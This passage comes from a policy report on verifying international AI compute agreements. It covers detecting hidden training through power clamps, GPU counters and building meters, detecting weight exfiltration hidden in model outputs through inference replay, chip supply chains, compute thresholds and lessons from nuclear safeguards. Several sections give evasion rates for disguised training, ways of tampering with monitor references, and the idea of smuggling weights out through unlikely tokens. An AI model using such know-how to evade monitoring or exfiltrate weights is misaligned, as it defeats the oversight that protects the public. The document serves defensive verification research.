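*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) uses replay to detect attempts to smuggle a model's parameters out of a data centre by hiding them in its answers. A model normally picks each token partly at random. A verifier who knows the random seed can estimate how likely an honest chip was to produce each token, and hiding data in the answers requires unlikely tokens. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the check limited hidden information to less than 0.5% of the output, at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. Stealing a 1-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one day. The limit called for in the sceptical essay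 on slowing training is 0.01%, so the method might have to improve up to fifty-fold to meet it.

Training is harder to repeat exactly because small differences build up from one step to the next. Developers can prevent these differences with software that fixes the order of every operation. Two AI companies, DeepSeek and Thinking Machines, reportedly use such software in production training runs, and Thinking Machines puts the slowdown at 5%. This lets a developer repeat its own training, but a verifier would have to get the same result on a machine it trusts, using the developer's code and data.

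### Telling training from inference

A verifier who cannot see the code can still observe the chip's physical behavior. Each training step ends with a parameter update, which inference never needs. Memory speed limits this update, so the arithmetic units do less work and the chip briefly draws less current.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. They recorded 930 five-second traces from 17 open language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, and from 25 workloads unrelated to AI. A random forest classifier, in which many decision trees vote on the answer, separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

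They then disguised training as inference in four ways and recorded another 680 traces. They trained the classifier on three disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88% under the hardest. A second test, specifically for the parameter update, raised the detection rate for the hardest disguise to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69%, so a cheat would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chips to train at the original speed.

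Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the counters built into Nvidia's chips to record power, temperature, memory use and similar figures once a second. They tested nine types of chip, from a laptop chip to the B200, a newer data-centre chip than the H200. They did 1,404 runs on up to eight chips at a time, including training models with up to 70 billion parameters. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. Reading the counters does not slow the chip down, whereas a rival method that profiles each calculation adds at least 1,200% to the running time.

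Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented 20 families of disguise and retrained the classifier after each round. It always detected disguises it had been trained on but often missed new ones. The hardest to detect were those designed with knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier, which caught 43 to 87% of them before it was trained on them. Its detection rate was higher on servers where several chips trained together, at least 99.6%, because the chips also exchange data in recognisable patterns.

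Nine readings a second from each of 100,000 chips, at four bytes per reading, come to only about 300 gigabytes a day. A verifier could store them for years and search them again whenever it learned of a new disguise, so a cheater would have to fool future classifiers as well as the present one.

The operator's own software reads the counters and could report false figures. Rahman and Tajdari assume that protected hardware would prevent this. A clamp belongs to the verifier, so it avoids this problem as long as someone guards it.

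### A monitor that learns only the declared work

Classifiers like these need examples of training workloads and, ideally, of every way to disguise them. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead tested a monitor that learns what the declared work looks like and treats everything else as suspicious.

The declared work was inference with a small language model of 168 million parameters on one H200 chip. Kimpson recorded the current while the chip was reading a prompt, generating an answer or sitting idle, and cut the recordings into five-second windows. An algorithm called an isolation forest then scored how unusual each window was compared with the declared work. Kimpson set the threshold at the score that only 5% of windows exceeded in further recordings of declared work, made on a different day.

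A new window starts every second, and the alarm goes off when three out of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

On the test day, Kimpson hid 192 bursts of training inside the declared inference. They lasted from five seconds to four minutes, and the recording cut four short. The monitor was in alarm during each of the other 188. When it was not already in alarm, it typically raised one about three seconds after the first training step. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work with no training.

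The perfect score is slightly weaker evidence than it seems. The alarm was already on when 47 of the 188 bursts began, and a monitor that catches only 98.5% of bursts would still have about a 6% chance of catching 188 in a row. But missing one or two bursts in a hundred would be of little help to a cheater, who would need a great many bursts to train a useful model.

The false-alarm figure is much weaker evidence. The chip was idle for most of the 8.8 hours, and the monitor recorded it generating answers for less than half an hour. There were no false alarms in that time, but with so little data the true rate could be as high as six an hour. An alarm also shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which may not be AI work. The alarm was on 99.8% of the time when Kimpson ran ordinary non-AI calculations that were not in the declaration.

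The monitor depends on good recordings of the declared work. When Kimpson used only recordings of the chip generating answers, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the idle time, which any inspector would notice. The result was far worse when Kimpson added idle time to the recordings that set the threshold but not to those that trained the monitor. The threshold rose so high that the monitor missed all 188 bursts and raised no false alarms, so the device would have looked healthy to an inspector.

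Inspectors can expose that fault by deliberately running some training. The faulty monitor flagged 0.17% of it, while the working one flagged 100%. An operator can also keep the monitor from detecting training by tampering with the reference recordings. The same test does not always reveal this, so inspectors have to supervise the recording from start to finish.

Kimpson also tried two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One detected the hidden training but also labelled every window of prompt reading as training. The other rarely made that mistake but completely missed one of the hidden runs. Both studies used the same type of chip, so a verifier can't assume that a published classifier will work without further testing, even on the type of chip it was developed on.

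### False alarms across 100,000 chips

One false alarm in 8.8 hours is tolerable for a single chip, but if 100,000 chips each raised false alarms at that rate, inspectors would receive about 270,000 a day. At six an hour per chip, they would receive more than 14 million a day.

Rahman and Tajdari's error rate gives a similar picture. Their classifier wrongly labels 3.06% of 30-second windows as training, and a chip goes through 2,880 such windows a day. If none of the 100,000 chips were training, the number of false alarms each day would be

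100,000 × 2,880 × 0.0306 ≈ 8.8 million

At an error rate of 3.06%, the classifier would wrongly flag about 3,060 of the 100,000 chips at any moment. Inspectors could not investigate that many, but they could monitor the total number of flags, because a large training run occupies thousands of chips at once. If the errors were independent, the number of false flags would rarely differ from 3,060 by more than about 160. A hidden run on 1,000 chips would add nearly 1,000 flags, well outside that range.

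The errors probably aren't independent, though. A software update could change the behaviour of every chip at once. A reference that Kimpson built from about four minutes of one day's recording flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce 29,000 flags without any hidden training. Recording the reference over several days, as Kimpson recommends, should help, but nobody will know how much until someone tries it on many chips.

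Longer tests would at least establish the false-alarm rate. To show with 95% confidence that 100,000 chips would produce fewer than ten false alarms a day, researchers would need 720,000 chip-hours of testing without a false alarm. That would take 82 years on one chip, or just over seven hours on 100,000.

At Kimpson's sampling rate, clamps on that many chips would also record about 3.5 petabytes of data a day, so the verifier would probably have to analyse the signals close to the chips and protect the computers that analyse them.

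### Metering the whole building

One power meter for a whole data centre would raise far fewer alarms. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes a method for identifying large training runs by the rhythm of their power use. During training, the chips calculate at high power, then exchange results at lower power, and repeat this cycle about once a second. Inference has no shared rhythm, because requests arrive and finish at different times. The method can follow the training rhythm even as it speeds up or slows down.

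In simulated power data, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so one building would produce about three false alarms a day. A stricter test that combines a whole day's readings raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. A fairly ordinary meter is enough if it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second.

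Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight ways of hiding the rhythm of training, and only one seriously weakened detection. Its strongest form hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, although a full day of monitoring still detected 87% of the runs. It also made learning less efficient. When the researchers trained a 30-million-parameter model on one A100, the H100's predecessor, reaching the same result with this method took 93% more compute.

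The detection rates depend on the simulation's accuracy. Its model of training power is based on published measurements, but the researchers devised the model of inference power themselves and have not compared it with a real data centre. Some legitimate work, such as large batches of inference, could have a similar power rhythm and cause false alarms. Batteries that smooth a data centre's demand on the grid could hide the rhythm from a meter outside, in which case the verifier would need a meter between the batteries and the chips.

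A regulator that can detect training still doesn't know how much compute the operator used, which is what a compute report states. In their other paper, Kimpson and colleagues examined how tightly power readings can bound that amount. The energy used per operation depends on the number format, the numbers themselves and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls, so an operator can do the declared work in an energy-saving way and use the saved energy for hidden work.

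They used measurements on A100s to calculate how much hidden work even a perfect meter might not rule out. They express it as a share of the work the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format. The share can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a shorter format that the chip processes faster. The last column below assumes the same shares apply to H100s.

| Case | Hidden work as a share of capacity | Time for 100,000 H100s to reach 10^26 hidden operations |
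|---|---|---|
| Power readings alone, worst case | 116% | 10 days |
| A schedule built to use the same energy as honest work | At least 41% | 29 days or less |
| Power readings with the strictest extra checks | 5.9% | 6.5 months |

The extra checks include repeating the declared work under the conditions the verifier observed. All three results depend on the declared work having taken place, which a verifier cannot confirm with a meter. Power readings are therefore a poor way to check a compute total unless the verifier can also repeat some of the work.

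### The price of confidential mode

Companies can already buy chips that offer Confidential Computing and attestation, so researchers have measured how much the protection reduces performance. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025) found in *Confidential LLM Inference* that inference on H100s slowed by 4 to 8%. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports much larger performance losses on one H100, of 17.7% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 21.1% for one with 30 billion.

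Software settings can account for differences of this size. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran models with up to 397 billion parameters on a server with eight B200s. Confidential computing slowed inference by 1 to 3% with well-chosen settings and by 30 to 40% with poor ones. The slowdown came from encrypting commands to the chips and data moving between them, while the calculations hardly slowed down. Training on all eight chips slowed by 10 to 13%. On a cluster of 100,000 chips, the same slowdown would be equivalent to losing 10,000 to 13,000 of them.

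The benchmark comes from Confidential.ai, which has an obvious interest in reporting low overhead, but each comparison used the same machine with the protection on and off, which is the right method. It did not measure the overhead of attestation or of traffic between servers. It also did not test whether the protection is secure, and security researchers have repeatedly broken protections of this kind. A national regulator could reasonably ask for confidential mode at this level of overhead.

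The B200s that Asad and Grunseid tested also encrypt the links between chips. O'Gara and colleagues had proposed this encryption as a way to check which chips work together, so the basic function already exists in hardware on sale. The benchmark measured the encryption's overhead but did not test whether encryption could prove the size of a cluster.

### Taps, enclosures and memory wipes

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND paper from July 2025, listed equipment that still had to be built or found among existing products, including network taps, analogue sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and small computing clusters that both sides could secure. It also called for pilot programmes and for tests in which outsiders try to break the equipment.

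Since then, the sensors have made the most visible progress. Amodo Design, an engineering company, provides researchers with chips already fitted with measuring equipment, and it hosted the H200s used in both clamp experiments. The retrofit that Cankaya proposed in June 2026, which includes taps and a sealed room, is still a design.

Amodo Design has also tried to wipe the memory of a rack of AI servers and prove it was wiped. Its initial test reportedly took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped, far short of the sceptical essay's requirement of a wipe every few minutes.

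### How mature the parts are

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most were the least developed. These include on-chip meters that count operations, which Ansari estimates are years from wide use. The paper also reported that no published study had measured false alarms when detecting training from power use. Within eight months, the clamp and meter experiments had produced some figures, which suggests that research on external sensors can move quickly.

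| Component | Maturity | Largest test | Attempts to defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning and training-data checks | Laboratory scale | Small image and language models | Yes; researchers broke proof-of-learning |
| Replay of inference | Laboratory scale, plus a small trial on commercial services | Model with 30 billion parameters | Data hidden in the model's answers |
| Repeatable training | Production hardware, by companies' own accounts | Company training runs | Not shown |
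| Counters in the chip | Production hardware | Eight chips; 70 billion parameters | 20 families of disguise, but no false readings |
| Current clamp | Production hardware | One H200; 21 billion parameters | Several disguises, none tuned to Kimpson's monitor |
| Power meter for a building | Simulation only | No real data centre | Eight simulated disguises |
| Compute total from power readings | Laboratory scale | A100s | Worst case calculated |
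| Confidential Computing | Production hardware | Eight B200s; 397 billion parameters | Yes; researchers have broken such protections |
| Memory wipe with proof | First test | One rack | Not shown |
| On-chip compute meter | Not shown, according to Ansari | No working prototype | Not shown |
| Network taps and tamper-proof enclosures | Not shown, according to the RAND group in 2025 | None listed | Not shown |

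The largest experiments in detecting hidden training used eight chips, whereas a large cluster may have 100,000. Some of the task may be easier at that size, because a big training run leaves traces on thousands of chips at once, but describing the permitted work will be harder. Kimpson's monitor had to learn only three states of one small model, but a commercial data centre may run hundreds of models for thousands of customers and change them every week.

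Rahman and Tajdari collected about 117 chip-hours of readings, which a data centre with 100,000 chips produces in roughly four seconds. A much larger test would not need new equipment, because Nvidia's data-centre chips already have the necessary counters. The main obstacle is finding an owner who will share the readings.

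## What trends in AI say about counting compute

Governments count compute because it has been a good guide to what AI models can do, training a leading model has meant running one enormous job at a large site, and a few companies make nearly all the chips. These reasons depend on how developers and chipmakers work, which changes faster than governments write treaties. Some changes would make an accurate compute figure less useful for identifying dangerous models, and others would make the figure harder to verify.

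### Compute as a guide to capability

A compute threshold identifies the dangerous models only if models below it are reliably less capable. Developers keep finding better training methods and data, so each year they need less compute to reach a given level of capability. Researchers call this a gain in algorithmic efficiency.

The best-known estimate is based on 231 language models that appeared between 2012 and 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the pre-training compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.7x a year, which most people round to 3x. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2x to 6x.

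Most newer estimates are higher, and they are even less certain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score C. They assumed that C rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year and k averaged 0.168. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Separating k from b requires families of models that a developer trained with the same recipe at different sizes. The data included only three, all of them versions of Meta's Llama. One family gave a yearly gain of 4x and another gave 20x, and the full range runs from 1x, meaning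 no gain, to 50x.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) instead looked for the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute. The median gain was 16x a year, and a weighted average gave 60x. In the paper's online discussion, the author concedes that some of the steepest results depend heavily on one model, Grok 3, and expects about 20x for the following year. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds only 1.6x a year when the amount of data and model size stay fixed.

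Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* found that published estimates have uncertainty ranges stretching from 1.1x to 300x. Its author, who had helped produce some of those estimates, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and guesses that the rate is 10x a year.

The table applies these rates to a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. At 40% utilisation, training it in a year would take about 8,000 H100s.

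| Estimate | Yearly gain | Range | FLOP needed after three years | H100s for a year-long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6x | Not given | 2.4 × 10^25 | 2,000 |
| Language models of 2012–2023 | 3x | 2x to 6x | 3.7 × 10^24 | 300 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6x | 1x to 50x | 4.6 × 10^23 | 37 |
| Epoch AI | 10x | 2x to 50x | 10^23 | 8 |
| MIRI | 20x | 2x to 200x | 1.3 × 10^22 | 1 |

If the requirement falls 3x a year, it falls 27-fold in three years. At 6x a year, it falls 216-fold. A small company could keep 37 H100s in one room, and no existing method of counting chips could rule out a cluster of that size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that a verifier has to keep widening the pool of hardware it monitors, or start with a large one. At some point the pool can't be widened any further. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects compute-based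 governance to become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

One good argument for still counting compute is that small clusters do not get the full benefit of these gains. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and with its predecessor, the LSTM. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching an easy target but 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one that took more compute. They estimate that 88% of the efficiency gains up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data, two changes whose benefits grow with scale. If that is right, somebody training on 300 hidden chips has gained much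 less from past progress than the headline rates imply. But the experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP, and the conclusion depends on extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP, 100,000 times as much.

Epoch AI suspects, however, that much of the measured progress comes from better data, which a small developer can get by copying it or by distilling a stronger model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Strong models to distil are easy to find, since anyone can download open-weight models, and the best of these trailed the best closed models by only four months in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

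The strongest evidence that compute matters to model performance comes from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026). The paper studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and tried to separate the effect of training compute from the effects of release date and developer. Ten times the compute more than doubled the odds of a correct answer, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%. For the best models, compute accounted for 80 to 90% of performance. A government that wants to know who could build the next leading model therefore has good reason to look at who has the most compute.

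But the same study suggests that a model's FLOP total is a limited guide to its scores. Across all 809 models, training compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores. Even after allowing for developer and release date, a model at the 90th percentile for compute efficiency was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. The smallest model from a major developer to reach a modest fixed score needed one-fiftieth as much compute by the end of the period as at the beginning.

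A larger and more recent data set supports the same conclusion. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score a developer can expect from a given amount of pre-training compute. The estimates held up well for newer models on four of six tests, but in mathematical reasoning, the scores achievable with the same compute kept rising.

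Automated research could speed this up. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that if AI systems could keep improving AI software by themselves, hardware limits would no longer prevent very rapid progress. Gundlach and colleagues' finding gives reason to doubt this, because gains that depend on scale still need more compute.

As algorithms get faster, a declaration of 50,000 H100s remains equally difficult to verify, but the regulator can conclude less and less from it about which models are dangerous.

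### The single large training run

Most reporting laws require a report when a single training run crosses a compute threshold. This suited the way developers worked until about September 2024. Until then, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models took about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, the later stage that refines the model's behaviour.

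Reasoning models changed the balance between pre-training and post-training. These models work through a problem step by step before they answer. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the new methods let developers reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. A developer that might have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now spend $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training.

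OpenAI seems to have used this to make GPT-5 with less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search. If the previous trend had continued, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* A regulator who ranked OpenAI's models by training compute would have put the weaker GPT-4.5 above GPT-5. Mertens and colleagues' data end with GPT-4.5, so their result for leading models has not been tested on GPT-5.

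Epoch thought the dip would be temporary. By one 2025 estimate, developers could increase reinforcement learning compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months, and any further increase would take as much compute as enlarging the whole run. Epoch therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. The argument is persuasive about total compute, but a rising total would not mean a return to training runs in which pre-training used nearly all the compute.

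Reinforcement learning makes a run's compute harder to measure because the model spends much of its time generating answers, which leaves the chips less busy. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes utilisation of 15 to 35% for pre-training and 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning. Over 29 days, 100,000 H100s would perform 8.7 × 10^25 FLOP at 35% utilisation and 1.2 × 10^25 at 5%, so an inspector who doesn't know what kind of training it was could be off by a factor of seven. A law could avoid this problem by requiring reports in chip-hours, which do not depend on utilisation.

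Generating answers is also genuine inference, so a monitor that looks for training could miss that part of the run.

The final training run also accounts for a shrinking share of the compute to be reported. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* says that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to press reports. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, when its flagship model needed less training compute than the one before. Reported compute would have fallen that year under a rule that excludes experiments, as the European Commission's rule does for failed ones.

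Developers can also improve a model's answers after training by letting it compute for longer. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, extra inference is often a more efficient use of compute than extra reinforcement learning for problems that a model can solve at all. Barnett finds this somewhat reassuring, because if dangerous results take a great deal of inference, only owners of large clusters can get them, and a verifier would already be watching those clusters. That reassurance may not last, since Epoch also finds that the cost of reaching a given capability falls rapidly.

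A declaration of total chips covers all of these uses, so the shift towards reinforcement learning and inference is only a minor problem for a hardware registry, though it is a serious one for laws that count training runs.

### Training across separate sites

Observers can find large data centres partly because developers have a strong incentive to put their chips in one place. During ordinary training, the chips exchange updates at every step, about once a second. For a model with 1 trillion parameters, each update is about 2 terabytes in 16-bit numbers. Cables inside a building can carry that much data every second, but connections between cities generally cannot.

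OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across more than one cluster. Its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said that no single cluster had enough compute and that "we had to go to multicluster training" (quoted in Lockwood, *GPT 4.5*). A leading developer can therefore split a run of this size, but the remark doesn't establish how far apart the clusters were or how much efficiency OpenAI lost. The distance matters because two halls joined by fast private cables would be no harder to find than one.

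Researchers are developing training methods that work over slower connections. In one, DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. If they combined them every 500 steps, average traffic in the example would fall from 2 terabytes per second to 4 gigabytes per second, which is heavy but feasible over commercial fibre. The copies diverge between exchanges, so longer gaps tend to waste some of the training. Barnett notes that leading AI companies and smaller groups continue to publish research on efficient distributed training.

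A state that wanted to hide its training could accept a large loss of efficiency. If training at separate sites doubled the compute needed, algorithmic progress at 3x a year would make up for that in less than eight months. Twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each could perform 10^26 operations in 29 days without the loss, or 58 days with it. Each site would draw about 7 megawatts, which is ordinary for a data centre.

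Barnett suggests several defences. A regime could limit how much memory an unmonitored cluster may have, or lower the number of chips at which monitoring starts. Internet providers could look for the traffic patterns of distributed training, although a competent adversary might disguise them. Intelligence agencies could search for the sites directly. The limit on memory seems the most useful because it restricts the hardware, but inspectors would still have to find that hardware.

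Commercial trends are more reassuring. The largest sites keep growing, and Barnett says most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. But the number of chips elsewhere is growing too. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. A regulator who watched only those developers would probably miss more than half of the world's working AI compute.

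Spreading chips over many sites makes it easier for a dishonest owner to hide them, because 20 small sites are much harder to find with satellite images and power records than one large site. An honest owner can still add up the chips across all the sites.

### Who makes the chips

The records of the few companies that make the chips are the best independent check on whether a chip declaration is complete. If production spread to companies or countries that do not share their records, nobody could tell how many chips a declaration left out.

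American companies' production of AI chips is becoming less dependent on Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. That was twice as much computing power as in the previous quarter. Having more designers to track makes counting slightly more work but not much less reliable, because they still depend on a few foundries, memory makers and packaging plants. Outsiders can track those suppliers too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a tracker, launched in May 2026, that estimates how much advanced logic, memory and packaging each leading designer uses.

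China is building a supply chain that those records do not cover. American rules keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, written in early 2025, explains how the Chinese foundry SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend AI chips without them. SMIC uses older machines and prints fine patterns in several passes, which produces more defects. Rhodium cites a press report that the yield, the share of chips that work, had risen from 20% to 40% within a year.

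Doubling the yield doubles the number of working chips from the same number of silicon wafers, so an inspector who knew exactly how many wafers SMIC had processed, but not its yield, could be wrong about its output by a factor of two. The inspector would need test records from inside the factory or a count of finished chips, and either would require Chinese consent.

Memory is the tighter constraint on China's production. Ascend chips depended entirely on high-bandwidth memory from South Korea, and the United States restricted its export to China in December 2024. Huawei had about six months' warning from press reports and stockpiled the memory. Once the stockpile runs out, China will need its own supply. Until then, records of past memory shipments give outsiders a rough upper limit on the number of Ascend chips, but that limit will no longer hold if Chinese manufacturers learn to make the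 memory at scale.

Rhodium expected SMIC to make more chips with fewer defects as long as its foreign machines kept working, and Japan and the Netherlands still allowed their companies to service them. But US officials expected China to fall further behind as Nvidia's newer chips went into use elsewhere. Epoch later estimated that Huawei's Horinger site has 7% of the capacity of the largest American site. This fits the officials' view, but a single site is weak evidence about national production.

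Even modest Chinese chip production would matter to a verifier, because 1% of the world's AI compute could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about two weeks. Smuggled chips first appear in an American company's accounts, but chips that China designs, makes and installs may not appear in any foreign accounts.

Barnett thinks new chips are much easier to track than chips already sold. He doubts that a radically simpler way of making them will appear soon, because new manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature. He recommends that governments let chipmaking equipment spread only to countries likely to accept verification later. That might prevent a third supply chain, but it is too late to prevent the Chinese one. An agreement between the United States and China would need access to the factories on both sides.

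### The case against thresholds, and the proposed repairs

In 2024, Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, published an influential critique, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold to work. She recommended thresholds that change as the field does, used alongside other measures of risk. GPT-5 was later a good example in support of her argument.

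*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* accepts much of this but defends thresholds for a narrower purpose, as a filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, with a way to update the number. It also points out that a developer can estimate compute before training starts, whereas capabilities sometimes appear without warning. Early versions of GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic, and the ability emerged abruptly at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. This defence works well for the biggest developers but is much weaker for a small team that distils a dangerous model from a larger one, because the filter would never catch the result.

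Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on which models the law is meant to cover. If it is meant to cover every model above a fixed level of capability, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP has to fall to 10^25 within about 25 months if efficiency improves 3x a year, or within 15 months at 6x. If it is meant to cover only the leading models, the threshold has to rise, because the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about 5x a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At that rate, the threshold would have to increase tenfold every 17 months. A legislature has to choose between these two aims, and each time it lowers the threshold, the law covers more developers, including smaller ones.

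Another proposal is to base the duty on how much a company spends. Spending includes experiments, reinforcement learning and inference, so it doesn't matter how a developer divides its work, and financial auditors already check company accounts. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic would have fallen just below a trigger of $500 million a year in 2023, but it now spends that much in about five days. The trigger would miss efficient small developers, and it would be nearly useless against a government programme with a secret budget.

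A capability trigger, like the one for cyber operations in the American order of June 2026, works only if officials know there is a model to test. Barnett, who wants developers to report capabilities, admits that test results are hard to translate into a level of risk. Existing tests also often miss important abilities.

He would also make developers report their hardware stockpiles. A chip count stays meaningful however a company trains its models and wherever it keeps its machines, but it gives little information about any particular model. At 40% utilisation, the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could perform 10^26 operations in under two days, and the count would not show whether they had done so. A domestic regulator deciding which model to test would need more information. Two rival governments might find the count more useful, because a limit on each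 side's chips would restrict every training method at once. That limit would have to fall over time to offset better algorithms.

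## What other verification regimes show

Nobody has run a verification system for AI compute at full scale, but for decades inspectors have checked reports about uranium, nerve agents, missiles and carbon dioxide. Unlike laboratory tests, those regimes can provide evidence about institutions: what inspectors cost, how long it takes before they start work, and what happens when a state refuses to let them in.

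| Regime | What it counts | How it checks reports | Staff and budget | Years from proposal to inspections | One known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Nuclear material, by weight | Accounts, measurements, cameras, visits | About 2,500 staff in the whole agency; €171 million for verification in 2026 | About 9 for single reactors, nearly 20 for whole countries | Missed Iraq's secret programme until 1991 |
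| Chemical weapons | Weapons, factories, some industrial chemicals | Visits to declared sites | About 500 staff; a little over €80 million a year | 17 | Syria used sarin after declaring its stocks |
| US–Russian missile treaties | Missiles and launchers | Data exchange, 10 to 28 visits a year, satellites | Each side's own inspectors; no joint agency | About 16 after the first treaty | Russia developed a banned missile, by the US account |
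| Nuclear test bans | Nuclear explosions | About 300 sensor stations | Roughly 300 staff; $131 million in 2020 | More than 60, and no inspections yet | A suspected test in 1979 that nobody has resolved |
| EU emissions trading | Tonnes of carbon dioxide | Accredited private verifiers | No central inspectorate; companies pay the verifiers | About 6 | Governments issued too many permits |

### Nuclear safeguards

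The IAEA started small. *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured* (Di Sario, 2026) retells a legend that visitors in 1957 could reach its safeguards department through a hotel laundry room. Today almost every state without nuclear weapons must declare to the agency how much nuclear material it has and where. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) describes how inspectors check these declarations and asks what would carry over to AI chips.

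Each facility keeps accounts of its material, and inspectors test whether they balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg, ships 150 kg and ends with 542 kg, then 8 kg is missing. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for one bomb, although critics think a bomb could need several times less. Measurement error makes the calculation harder at large plants, because 8 kg is only 0.1% of the plutonium at a plant that handles 8 tonnes a year.

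Someone could divert nuclear material by taking a lot from a few containers or a little from many, so inspectors make quick, rough measurements of many containers and precise measurements of a random sample. For the most sensitive material, they aim for a 90 to 95% chance of detecting a diversion. Operators must also report certain deliveries and then hold the material for a set time, during which inspectors may arrive at short notice. A compute regime could copy this rule by having data centres declare each shipment of chips and leave it in place for a week.

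Nuclear verification is cheap by the standards of the AI industry. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allots it €171.4 million in 2026, the largest item in the agency's operating budget. Inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field last year and worked at over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. Those figures imply a budget of about €120,000 per facility and an average of 38 people in the field each day. A data centre with 100,000 H100s contains around $3 billion worth of chips, so an inspection bill of that size would be less than 0.01% of their value.

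Funding the agency is still a problem, and a government that dislikes inspections can weaken them by paying late. The agency's members approved no budget increase, even to cover inflation, while its workload grew. The EU complained that €124.2 million of the 2025 contributions, nearly a third of the total, was still unpaid.

The accounts of declared nuclear material have been reliable. Baker found no case in which a state tried to divert a bomb's worth of material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria built secret facilities instead, and the IAEA failed to notice them. Its negotiators had tended to assume that intelligence agencies would find and report any secret facilities.

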